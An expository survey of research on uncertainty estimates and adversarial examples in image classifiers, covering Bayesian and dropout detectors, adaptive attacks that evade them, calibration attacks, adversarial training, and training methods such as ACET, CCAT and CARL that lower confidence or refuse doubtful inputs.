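An ensemble replaces the random runs with separately trained networks, which costs more because someone has to train each of them. A Bayesian neural network treats the weights themselves as uncertain. It starts from a prior distribution over the weights $w$, and the training data $D$ turn this into a posterior distribution, which favours weights that explain the data well. The prediction is an average over the posterior:

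$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a realistic network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), often called the gold standard, draws samples of the weights whose distribution gets closer to the true posterior the longer it runs, but it is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand parameters. Variational inference, of which dropout can serve as a crude form, is faster because it fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

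Dirichlet networks need only one forward pass. They output a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The expected probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of all the numbers, and a larger sum means a narrower distribution. For example, outputs of (1, 1) and (100, 100) both predict an even split between two classes, but under (1, 1) every split is equally plausible, while under (100, 100) only splits close to even are plausible.

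With several runs or networks, the choice of measure matters too. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compare the entropy of the averaged prediction with its mutual information, which subtracts the average entropy of the separate runs:

$$I = H\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Big) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

If a picture is ambiguous and two runs both give 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog", the entropy is 0.693 and the mutual information is 0, because the runs' predictions are identical. If one run gives 99% to "cat" and the other gives 99% to "dog", the average is still an even split with entropy 0.693, but the mutual information is 0.637. Mutual information therefore measures model uncertainty, the kind that should be high on an adversarial example.

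Mutual information measures disagreement as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy is never negative, so mutual information can't exceed the first of these terms. With two classes and an average confidence of 99%, it can be at most 0.056 nats. An attacker who makes the averaged prediction confident therefore also makes the measured disagreement small. Disagreement can protect a system only if it is hard to make the averaged prediction confident with a small change to the image.

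### Encouraging early results

*Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) reported that dropout networks mislabelled adversarial images but with high uncertainty, while an ordinary network was overconfident.

Feinman and colleagues built a detector that combined dropout uncertainty with a density estimate, which measures how closely the activity in the network's last hidden layer resembles that of training images with the predicted label. The detector had to separate attacked images from ordinary and noisy ones. Across all the attacks they tried, its AUROC was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.902 on SVHN and 0.855 on CIFAR-10.

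Dropout uncertainty usually failed to rise when an attack on CIFAR-10 images continued well past the point where the label changed. It was higher than on the original image in only 4.0% of cases, compared with 83.4% when the same attack stopped as soon as the label changed. The combined detector still worked because the density estimate fell for 98.8% of the images from the longer attack. But none of the attacks was designed to keep the density high, and the detector was trained on examples of the same attacks used to test it.

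Smith and Gal used larger photographs of cats and dogs. They ran each one 20 times through a network with dropout in its retrained final layers. The table shows results for the smaller of their two perturbation budgets. Both iterative methods take repeated gradient steps.

| Attack | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient, one step | 56.3% | 0.557 | 0.426 |
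| Basic iterative method | 90.0% | 0.728 | 0.071 |
| Momentum iterative method | 91.7% | 0.657 | 0.048 |

Entropy was a misleading signal of the iterative attacks, because the averaged prediction was more certain on attacked images than on the others. Mutual information was modestly useful for detecting them. Smith and Gal conclude that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, but their own figures for these photographs suggest the opposite. With dropout switched off, the basic iterative method changed the label in only 75.7% of attempts.

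They also found where dropout fails. They compressed MNIST digits into a two-dimensional map, turned points on the map back into images, and measured the network's uncertainty at each point. Far from any real digit, the map had "holes" where the images were nonsense but the network was confident. Combining several dropout networks removed some of the holes. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared dropout with HMC, a near-exact method, on MNIST and found that HMC did not have these holes. This suggested that the idea was sound but dropout was too crude an approximation.

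### Ten detectors retested

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten detectors from seven papers, including both of Feinman and colleagues' measures. They first used their own strong attack from 2016, assuming the attacker did not know a detector was in place. They then assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and designed an adaptive attack against it. To measure how much protection each detector added, they compared the average size of the change to the input that an attacker needed with and without the detector.

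| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | Always evaded; change 10% larger |
| Second network that inspects the image | Caught 98% on MNIST | Always evaded; change about 10% larger |
| Second network that inspects inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Evaded; change 34% larger |
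| Statistics of the pixels | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded |
| Classifier that uses only the main patterns in the pixels | Not reported | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Statistics of inner layers | Caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | Had already failed |
| Statistical comparison of whole sets of images | Failed on both datasets | Had already failed |
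| Density estimate | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST; change 86% larger |
| Dropout uncertainty | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Evaded in 98% of attempts; change 80% larger on MNIST, about five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image first | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | Evaded; change no larger |

Dropout held up best, and was the only detector that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. To pass it, an image has to fool the network almost regardless of which units are randomly dropped, which they found about as hard as fooling a network whose parameters the attacker has never seen. The changes were becoming visible to people on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 even a change five times as large remained invisible.

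Feinman and colleagues had relied on density estimates to catch the attacks that dropout missed. These estimates did slightly better than dropout on MNIST but did not help on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial examples looked more typical of their new class than the original images did of theirs.

The detector based on pixel statistics shows how a simple dataset can mislead. MNIST digits have an empty border, and the detector was picking up the faint grey marks that ordinary attacks leave there. These marks are a peculiarity of MNIST, and an attacker can avoid them by not changing the border.

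Carlini and Wagner considered randomisation the most promising direction. Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019) developed this idea in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*. For each image, their method chooses which units to keep with high probability so that the uncertainty is as low as possible. Clean images should then fall below the threshold more often, which reduces false alarms. They assume that the same adjustment will lower uncertainty less on attacked images, and they support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it.

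### The dispute over Bayesian networks

If crude approximation was the problem, a network closer to the true posterior should resist attacks. Carbone and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect this in 2020, and *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) develops the argument. A gradient attack needs to know which way to move each pixel. Natural images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images, and the training data say nothing about how the loss should change in directions that lead out of it. Some networks in the posterior will have a loss that rises in such a direction, and others a loss that falls. In an idealised limit, with unlimited data, infinitely wide networks and an exact posterior, these slopes cancel:

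$$\mathbb{E}_{w \mid D}\big[\nabla_x L(x, w)\big] = 0$$

where $L(x,w)$ is the loss of the network with weights $w$. If the loss of one network rises by 3 per unit of change and that of another falls by 3, the average gives the attacker no direction, even though each network is vulnerable alone. The argument covers attacks that follow gradients. It does not show that no adversarial example exists.

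Carbone and colleagues also reported that small Bayesian networks, trained with HMC or variational inference, withstood gradient attacks. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) accept the theory but reject the experiments. They found implementation errors in the published code behind several positive results, including Smith and Gal's, and report that the apparent robustness disappeared once they fixed the errors.

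Feng and colleagues then trained their own Bayesian networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They used HMC, dropout, a standard form of variational inference and a newer form known for good uncertainty estimates. Relatively simple attacks made all of the networks misclassify images, and the networks' uncertainty failed to expose the attacks even when the attacker had tried only to change the label. The attacks also caused networks that should have rejected unfamiliar pictures to reject mostly ordinary ones.

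The HMC result matters most for the dispute. Smith and Gal could explain dropout's failures by its poor approximation, but that explanation is much weaker for HMC, the standard reference method. The result means that the theorem's idealised limit is a poor guide to networks people can train, though it doesn't refute the theorem, because HMC samples from small networks with limited data are still far from that limit. The evidence on large Bayesian networks is thinner, because HMC can't handle them and any failure of a method that needs less computation can be blamed on its approximation.

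Dirichlet networks have also failed to give reliable uncertainty estimates on altered inputs, according to earlier work cited in *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

Bayesian methods may still help if the attacker becomes part of the model. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, start from Feng and colleagues' finding that robustness does not come for free. They describe the attack as a random process $p(x' \mid x, w)$ that turns a clean input $x$ into an altered one $x'$, and derive two defences. The defence used during operation starts from the altered input and works out which clean inputs could have produced it, then averages the predictions for those. The other one works during training, and replaces the probability of each training label with an average over possible attacks:

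$$p(y \mid x, w) = \int p(y \mid x', w)\, p(x' \mid x, w)\, dx'$$

Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which all the probability rests on one worst attack and the weights take a single value. The version used during operation is resource-intensive. In its simplest form it must keep the whole training set available, and it needs the probability of each possible alteration, which is usually unknown for realistic attacks.

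Arce and colleagues report that training on a range of attacks can protect against kinds of attack not used in training. Their framework makes its assumptions explicit, but it requires good performance only on average over attacks, which is weaker than requiring it against the worst one. Suppose the assumed mix is 90% mild attacks and 10% severe ones, and the model gives the correct label 90% probability under a mild attack and 10% under a severe one. The average is 82%, but an attacker who knows this will use the severe attack every time, so the correct label will get only 10%.

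### Consistency under small changes

Other detectors change the input instead of the network. A label seems more trustworthy if it stays the same after a slight rotation or blur. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this idea with six mild changes: rotation by two degrees, small increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines how often the label stays the same with how little the confidence changes.

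The score was worse than plain softmax confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones on ordinary images. For standard convolutional networks with a retrained last layer, its average AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

A short derivation explains why. Let $\gamma$ be the top class's lead over the runner-up in logits, and let $\Delta$ be the amount by which a small change to the image moves the logits. Another class $j$ can overtake the top class only if it gains at least $\gamma$ on it, so a flip requires

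$$\gamma \leq \Delta_j - \Delta_{\text{top}} \leq \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

With a lead of 5, for example, the logits must move by at least 3.5. Because the original output already contains the lead, consistency can add information only if wrong predictions move further than right ones *with the same lead*. On ordinary images they hardly did. Among images with similar leads, the size of this movement predicted errors with an AUROC of just 0.515.

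An attack changes this, because it gives the wrong class a large lead that a blur may remove. Kalita and Singh predicted before the experiment that consistency would detect attacked images better than confidence, and tested 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 2/255, consistency had an AUROC of 0.83 and confidence 0.37. At 8/255, they were 0.73 and 0.02. A related score, which measures how far the network's internal representation moves under the same six changes, had a higher AUROC, between 0.89 and 0.94.

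They then tested four of the networks against an attacker who knew about the detector and also tried to keep the wrong label stable. The table shows the results as the attacker gave stability more weight.

| Budget | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC for detecting attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | None | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | Moderate | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | High | 6% | 0.09 |
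| 8/255 | None | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | Moderate | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | High | 9% | 0.05 |

With a high weight, the attacked images were more stable than clean ones and the detector was useless, but the attack changed very few labels. Kalita and Singh conclude that this attacker can fool the model or keep the image stable, but rarely both. That is less reassuring at the moderate setting, where 86% of attacks at 8/255 still changed the label while detection fell to 0.67, not far above guessing. They tried only this one adaptive objective and do not claim robustness.

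Consistency also helped with pictures damaged by random noise, where softmax confidence was badly inflated. Blur was the most useful of the six changes for these pictures because it removes some of the noise. A detector that combined consistency with confidence needed labelled examples of similar noise, and its advantage almost vanished when it was trained only on other kinds of damage.

### What a sound test requires

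To get past a detector, an attacker needs an image that the classifier labels wrongly with uncertainty $U(x')$ below the threshold $\tau$. An attack designed without the detector in mind is optimised only to produce the wrong label. If the detector catches the resulting images, this shows that one method of finding wrong labels tends to produce uncertainty above the threshold. It does not show whether wrongly labelled images also exist below the threshold, where an informed attacker will look for them.

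Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to show that a detector withstands a strong attacker who knows how it works and tries to fool both it and the classifier. Tests with weak attacks can be badly misleading. The detector that inspects inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks, but only 81% of stronger ones that were also designed without knowledge of it, and with far too many false alarms.

A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove that a detector is secure either. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on the dropout detector failed because it was hard to optimise, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then reformulated the attack and evaded the same detector in 98% of attempts. For networks with random or averaged outputs, Feng and colleagues add that the attack should target the averaged prediction the system actually uses, since some published tests used a weaker substitute.

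Evaluations need to report false alarms together with the detection rate. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly rejects 5% of normal inputs would have a respectable AUROC. But if one input in 10,000 is an attack, it will reject about 500 normal inputs for every attack it catches. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught at a 1% false alarm rate. For adaptive attacks, the most useful figure is the share of attempts that both change the label and pass the detector. This share can't be calculated from separate success and detection rates, like those in Kalita and Singh's table, because the attacks that change the label may not be the ones that pass the detector.

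Several detectors worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, so a result on MNIST alone is weak evidence that a detector works. Seven of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested had no public code, and Feng and colleagues found the errors they reported only because other researchers had published their code. Feng and colleagues also argue that claims of strong detection deserve as much scrutiny as claims of robust classification, because a theorem by Florian Tramèr, discussed later with the other proofs, connects the two.

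### Attacks that change only the confidence

Detectors of this kind look for inputs that make the classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker can also do harm by changing the classifier's confidence while leaving its answers the same. Emde and colleagues' attacks on calibration worked this way, as did an attack that Galil and El-Yaniv demonstrated in 2021. As Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues describe in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, the 2021 attack lowered a classifier's confidence on images it classified correctly and raised it on images it got wrong, within a perturbation budget.

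A system might accept answers above 90% confidence and send the rest to a person. If it classifies ten images, eight correctly with 95% confidence and two wrongly with 60%, it accepts only the right answers. A successful attack might lower the confidence of the right answers to 55% and raise that of the wrong ones to 99%. The classifier's accuracy is still 80%, but every answer the system now accepts is wrong. This attacker has to know the true labels to decide whether to raise or lower the confidence for each image.

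Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied four versions. One lowers confidence everywhere, one raises it everywhere, and one combines the two in the same way as Galil and El-Yaniv. The last gives each image a random confidence, which does less damage but produces scores that look more natural. They also worked out how bad the combined attack can get. If a classifier with $K$ classes has accuracy $q$, the worst possible expected calibration error (ECE) is

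$$q\Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big) + (1-q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

The first term comes from the correct predictions, whose confidence can't fall below $1/K$ without changing the label. The second comes from the wrong predictions, whose confidence rises to 100%. For a classifier with ten classes and 90% accuracy, the limit is 0.91.

Obadinma and colleagues attacked convolutional networks and vision transformers that classify images of everyday objects and traffic signs. Even black-box attacks severely distorted the models' confidence with few queries. Existing defences and recalibration methods had significant limitations, and so did two new ones designed to counter these attacks. One of these trains on attacked examples. The other, compression scaling, moves low confidence scores into a higher range. It assumes that a good classifier is usually confident and that most of the harm comes from lowered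 scores. It treats scores lowered by an attacker the same as scores that are low for a good reason, so it will also raise confidence on inputs that are doubtful.

Dang and colleagues extended these attacks to graph neural networks, which classify items by their connections, such as accounts in a payment network. The attacker adds or removes connections instead of changing pixels. A fraudster might link an account to trusted ones to make the model more certain that the account is legitimate, or add misleading links that lower its fraud score from 99% to 60%, too low for automatic action. Graphs are harder to attack this way because a connection can only be added or removed, not changed slightly, and doing so often changes the label too. Their method still raised calibration error substantially without changing accuracy.

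They also found that more accurate models, and those with more classes, were more vulnerable. This makes sense for attacks that lower confidence. If the attacker could push the confidence of every prediction down to $1/K$, the gap between accuracy $q$ and confidence would be $q - 1/K$, which grows with both accuracy and the number of classes.

Ledda and colleagues consider an attacker who doesn't know the true labels and forces uncertainty up or down. High uncertainty on every patient's data could overwhelm a hospital with unnecessary tests, while low uncertainty could let through cases a doctor should have checked. They measure the range of entropy an attacker can produce by changing an image within the perturbation budget, rather than testing each goal separately. A narrower range leaves less room for any of these attacks.

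Their analysis suggests that adversarial training narrows it. In an idealised problem with two classes and unlimited data, suppose the true probability of the likelier class is $z$, and an attacker can shift the network's output by $\beta$. Ordinary training leads to an output of $z$, whereas adversarial training leads to

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1)$$

If $z$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the output is 0.74. This deliberately makes the network less confident than the data justify. To raise the uncertainty to its maximum, an attacker has to reach the decision boundary, which adversarial training makes difficult. An attacker who wants to lower the uncertainty must reduce the entropy by more, because it starts higher.

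The argument about lowering uncertainty is the weaker of the two. The theorem proves that the starting point is higher, but not that the attacker can't move the output further to compensate. Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained image classifiers, and the results support their conclusion for entropy. They did not test measures based on disagreement because adversarially trained Bayesian networks are hard to find.

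## Experiments in training networks to lower their confidence

Most detectors leave the classifier unchanged and try to catch its mistakes afterwards. A more direct remedy is to change what the classifier learns. Ordinary training sets no target for the network's output on static, abstract patterns, or attacked images, so researchers have added such inputs to the training data, paired with the outputs they want.

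### An extra class for fooling images

In the simplest of these experiments, Nguyen and colleagues evolved fooling images against one network, labelled them as a new class, and trained a second network on the enlarged dataset with the ordinary loss. The softmax could then assign the new class probability that would otherwise go to a digit or an object. They then evolved fresh images against the second network to see whether it was harder to fool. All the evolved images came from CPPNs, the small networks that tend to produce regular patterns.

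On MNIST, the retraining didn't help. The researchers began with 6,000 fooling images, about as many as there are examples of each digit, and added 1,000 more in each later round. After fifteen rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. Evolution still produced unrecognisable images that the latest network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

Retraining worked much better on ImageNet. One round with a new class of 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the size of an ordinary class, lowered the median confidence on newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. Retraining did not prevent fooling when the new class was not enlarged in this way.

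Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a network can more easily tell CPPN images from photographs than from handwritten digits. They showed the retrained ImageNet network 70 recognisable pictures that Picbreeder users had bred with CPPNs. It put 45 in the fooling class, although it had never seen CPPN pictures like these. The network had apparently learned to recognise how an image was made rather than whether it shows an object. An attacker could presumably avoid the fooling class by making fooling images another way, such as by following gradients from noise.

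### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to give adversarial examples their correct labels. They used the loss

$$\tilde{J}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

where $J$ is the ordinary loss. The weight $\alpha$, which they set to 0.5, divides the emphasis between the original image and the version altered by the fast gradient sign method. The alterations change as the network does, so they always target its current weaknesses.

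On MNIST, the error rate under this attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its mistakes was still 81.4%, down from 97.6%, so an operator would have had little warning of them.

This follows from the objective, in which both terms reward a high probability for the correct label, even at the edge of the perturbation budget. Neither rewards lower confidence when the network can't identify that label. Adversarial training is designed to remove errors, so any drop in confidence on the errors that remain is a side effect.

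Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed a stronger version in 2017, which has since become standard. It trains the network's weights $w$ to solve

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta; w),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. The inner maximum is the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for a realistic network, so Madry and colleagues approximated it with PGD, starting from a random point within the budget. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images.

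This works better than the one-step method but leaves many errors. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that even the best adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard struggled to exceed 67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) repeats the figure. This figure describes the models of that period and is not a limit on the method.

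Rejecting doubtful answers would be valuable if a third of a classifier's answers are wrong under attack. Pang and colleagues tested rejection on CIFAR-10 with a confidence threshold that rejected at most 5% of correct answers.

| Training | Images | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 95.36% | 98.40% |
| Ordinary | Attacked with PGD | 0.22% | 0.18% |
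| Adversarial | Unaltered | 82.67% | 87.39% |
| Adversarial | Attacked with PGD | 53.58% | 57.23% |

The threshold raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack by less than four percentage points. Comparisons of many such networks have found them less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, but here the difference was too small for a lenient threshold to help much.

### Training for doubt on noise

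Hein and colleagues set out to lower confidence directly. They proved that a ReLU network becomes arbitrarily confident far from its training data, and they looked for a training method that would at least prevent this within the range of valid images. Their simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{CE}(x_i, y_i) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k\, \log p_k(Z)\Big]$$

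The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the training images. In the second, $Z$ is a noise image and $\max_k \log p_k(Z)$ is the logarithm of the network's confidence on it, which is lowest when every class gets the same probability. Half of each training batch was noise. The researchers made it by scrambling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then smoothing the result.

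Their stronger method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), lowers the highest confidence that a search can find near each noise image. It replaces the second term with

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon}\; \max_k\, \log p_k(u)\Big]$$

with epsilon set to 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10, followed by the AUROC for separating each kind of input from ordinary test images by confidence.

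| Input | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0%; 0.850 | 32.7%; 0.978 | 26.3%; 0.981 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 76.4%; 0.856 | 76.1%; 0.850 | 76.4%; 0.852 |
| Noise | 82.5%; 0.827 | 10.0%; 1.000 | 10.0%; 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0%; 0.035 | 98.5%; 0.032 | 11.2%; 0.999 |
| Adversarial examples | 100.0%; 0.034 | 100.0%; 0.014 | 63.3%; 0.512 |

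CEDA prevented overconfidence on random noise but not on noise that an attacker had adjusted. The network spread its confidence evenly across the classes for the noise images, but a search near those images still found ones that it classified with nearly 100% confidence. ACET prevented this too, even though the test used 200 search steps and training had used only 40. Neither method reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

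Confidence hardly changed on CIFAR-100 photographs, which show objects from other classes, so the benefit did not extend to every unfamiliar input. A network can learn to assign equal probability to every class when given noise without learning to do the same for photographs of unfamiliar objects.

ACET's average confidence on adversarial examples makes it look better at recognising them than it is. The average was 63.3%, far below the 94.8% on ordinary images, but the AUROC for separating the two by confidence was 0.512, about the same as guessing. These figures could both be true if the attacked images fall into two groups. For example, if half had a confidence of 100% and half had 27%, the average would be about 63%, but ordinary images would rank below the first group and above the second, giving an AUROC near 0.5.

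The published results are consistent with this. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of ordinary images accepted 59% of the adversarial examples, whereas the ordinary network's threshold accepted all of them, so a low threshold helped somewhat. But the AUROC was only 0.512, which means that the adversarial examples that passed must have had higher confidence than an ordinary image in about 80% of comparisons. Raising the threshold would have rejected ordinary images faster than adversarial examples.

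ACET's training included no adversarial examples, so any improvement on them was incidental. The attack was also strong, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. Against this attack, ACET reached an AUROC of 0.778 on house numbers but only 0.267 on CIFAR-100, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

ACET also made Hein and colleagues' scaling construction less effective. On CIFAR-10, the median factor by which they had to multiply noise to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3. After they clipped the pixel values to the valid range, the ACET network's confidence stayed above 95% on 3.4% of the images, compared with 99.9% of the images for the ordinary network.

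### Targets that fade with distance

Adversarial training trains a network to have full confidence in the correct label for every perturbation within the budget, and sets no target for larger ones. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) argues that a network can't sensibly extend high confidence to inputs further away, since some of them will be images of another class. Confidence split evenly between the classes is safer to extend. The paper's method, CCAT, therefore trains the network to become less confident as an attack changes the image more.

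For an image with correct label $y$ and an adversarial change $\delta$, the target probabilities are

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\,\text{onehot}(y) + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \Big(1 - \min\Big(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\Big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

where $\text{onehot}(y)$ gives the correct class 100% and $1/K$ is an even split over $K$ classes. The exponent $\rho$, which they set to 10, makes the target fade quickly. With ten classes, the correct label's target is 100% for the original image, 64% when the change uses 5% of the budget, 41% at 10% and barely more than 10% at half the budget.

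Half of each batch consists of unaltered images, which keep their normal labels. The attack used in training differs from the usual one in that it searches for the change that gives any wrong class the highest confidence, because a confidence threshold would reject a low-confidence error.

Stutz and colleagues give a small example in which CCAT avoids a contradiction in adversarial training. Suppose only two images exist, they belong to different classes, and they are exactly epsilon apart. Adversarial training teaches the network to keep each image's label even when an attacker turns it into the other image, so the best the network can do is label both as the more common class. CCAT teaches the network to split its confidence evenly between the classes on the altered versions, so the labels of the unaltered images determine the prediction and the network can classify both correctly.

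The tests on real images were adaptive. For each kind of attack, up to seven methods were run with many random restarts, and the most confident result for each image was kept. Nearly all the methods were designed to maximise confidence in a wrong answer. The researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of correct answers on unaltered images passed. The table gives the error rates on CIFAR-10 after rejection.

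| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| Each pixel changes by up to 0.03, as in training | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Each pixel changes by up to 0.06 | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Limit on the Euclidean length of the change | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Limit on the sum of all changes | 100% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| Up to 10 pixels change by any amount | 84.7% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
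| Fooling images made from noise (share accepted) | 83.3% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

CCAT did slightly worse than adversarial training against the attack both had trained on, but much better against kinds of attack that neither had seen. It also rejected every fooling image and, unlike adversarial training, kept its accuracy on unaltered images. It did worst when the familiar attack's budget doubled, which raised its error to 92.4%. On MNIST, however, low confidence did extend to a larger budget. When the budget rose from 0.3 to 0.4, CCAT's error was 11.9%, compared with 100% for adversarial training.

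In the paper's own tests on house numbers, the best single attack on CCAT produced an error of 23.6%, but combining all 84 runs of the seven attacks raised it to 39.1%. For the adversarially trained network, the corresponding figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take the larger increase for CCAT as a sign that it is harder to attack. It can equally mean that the attacks were missing many errors that a better search would find.

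Chen and colleagues later built an attack that tries each wrong class in turn as the target and keeps the most confident success. They measured a loss that, in its most lenient form, counts wrong answers that pass the confidence threshold and rejections of unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, CCAT had a loss of 0.723, while an adversarially trained network with a simple confidence threshold had 0.500. On house numbers, CCAT lost its clear advantage, with a loss of 0.547 against 0.539. Yet the threshold on both datasets should have helped CCAT, because it was stricter than in the original tests and rejected 5% of correct answers instead of 1%.

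Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their successful attacks are still evidence. Part of the original result held up in the re-test. On MNIST with the larger budget, CCAT's loss was 0.245, compared with 1.000 for the adversarially trained network. The new attacks limited only the change to each pixel, so they don't show how CCAT would fare against stronger versions of the other kinds of attack.

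### Learning when to refuse

CCAT uses the same confidence scores to choose a label and to decide whether to give it. Other methods train a separate output for deciding whether to refuse.

Pang and colleagues start from what they call true confidence, the probability a network gives to the *correct* label. If an operator could see it, rejecting low values would raise the adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD from 53.58% to 88.75%. Computing it requires knowing the right answer, so they train a small additional network, $A$, to estimate it. The result is the rectified confidence

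$$R(x) = \max_k p_k(x) \cdot A(x)$$

and training pushes $R(x)$ towards the probability of the correct label. The ideal value of $A$ is 1 when the answer is right and smaller when it is wrong.

They prove that this can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly if $A$ is accurate enough. Suppose $A$ is always within 0.25 of its ideal value and the system first rejects anything below 66.7% confidence. A right answer with 90% confidence then has an $R$ of at least 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675. If the answer is wrong, the correct label has at most 10% confidence, so the ideal $A$ is at most 0.11 and $R$ is at most 0.325, and a cut-off at 0.5 separates the two cases.

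The theorem assumes that $A$ remains accurate on attacked images, which an attacker would try to prevent. Pang and colleagues tested their method with adaptive attacks and reported consistent gains. But in Chen and colleagues' re-test on CIFAR-10, the method had a loss of 0.512, slightly worse than the 0.500 for adversarial training with a plain threshold.

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, add an "abstain" class to the classifier. Unlike Nguyen and colleagues' fooling class, it has no fixed set of examples. Their method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), minimises the ordinary loss on unaltered images plus a weighted loss on attacked ones, along with a penalty on how steeply the logits change. One version of the loss on an attacked image $\tilde{x}$ is

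$$\ell = -\log\big(p_y(\tilde{x}) + p_a(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $p_a$ that of abstaining. If the network gives 5% to the correct class and 90% to abstaining, this loss is only 0.05, whereas ordinary adversarial training would impose a loss of 3.0. The network can therefore satisfy the objective by classifying an attacked image correctly or by refusing it. On unaltered images, refusing counts as a mistake.

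Laidlaw and Feizi compared CARL with a simpler rule that needs no abstain class. Under this rule, an adversarially trained network attacks each input and refuses to answer if a change within a chosen margin alters the label. They tested CARL with six white-box attacks, and counted an image as an error if any of the six produced a wrong label without triggering a refusal. The results are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

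| Method | Right, no attack | Refused, no attack | Wrong, no attack | Wrong and accepted under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, never refuses | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Refuses within a margin of 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Refuses within a margin of 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, weight 1/2 | 82.1% | 3.7% | 14.2% | 55.2% |
| CARL, weight 1 | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
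| CARL, weight 4 | 54.3% | 45.3% | 0.4% | 13.9% |

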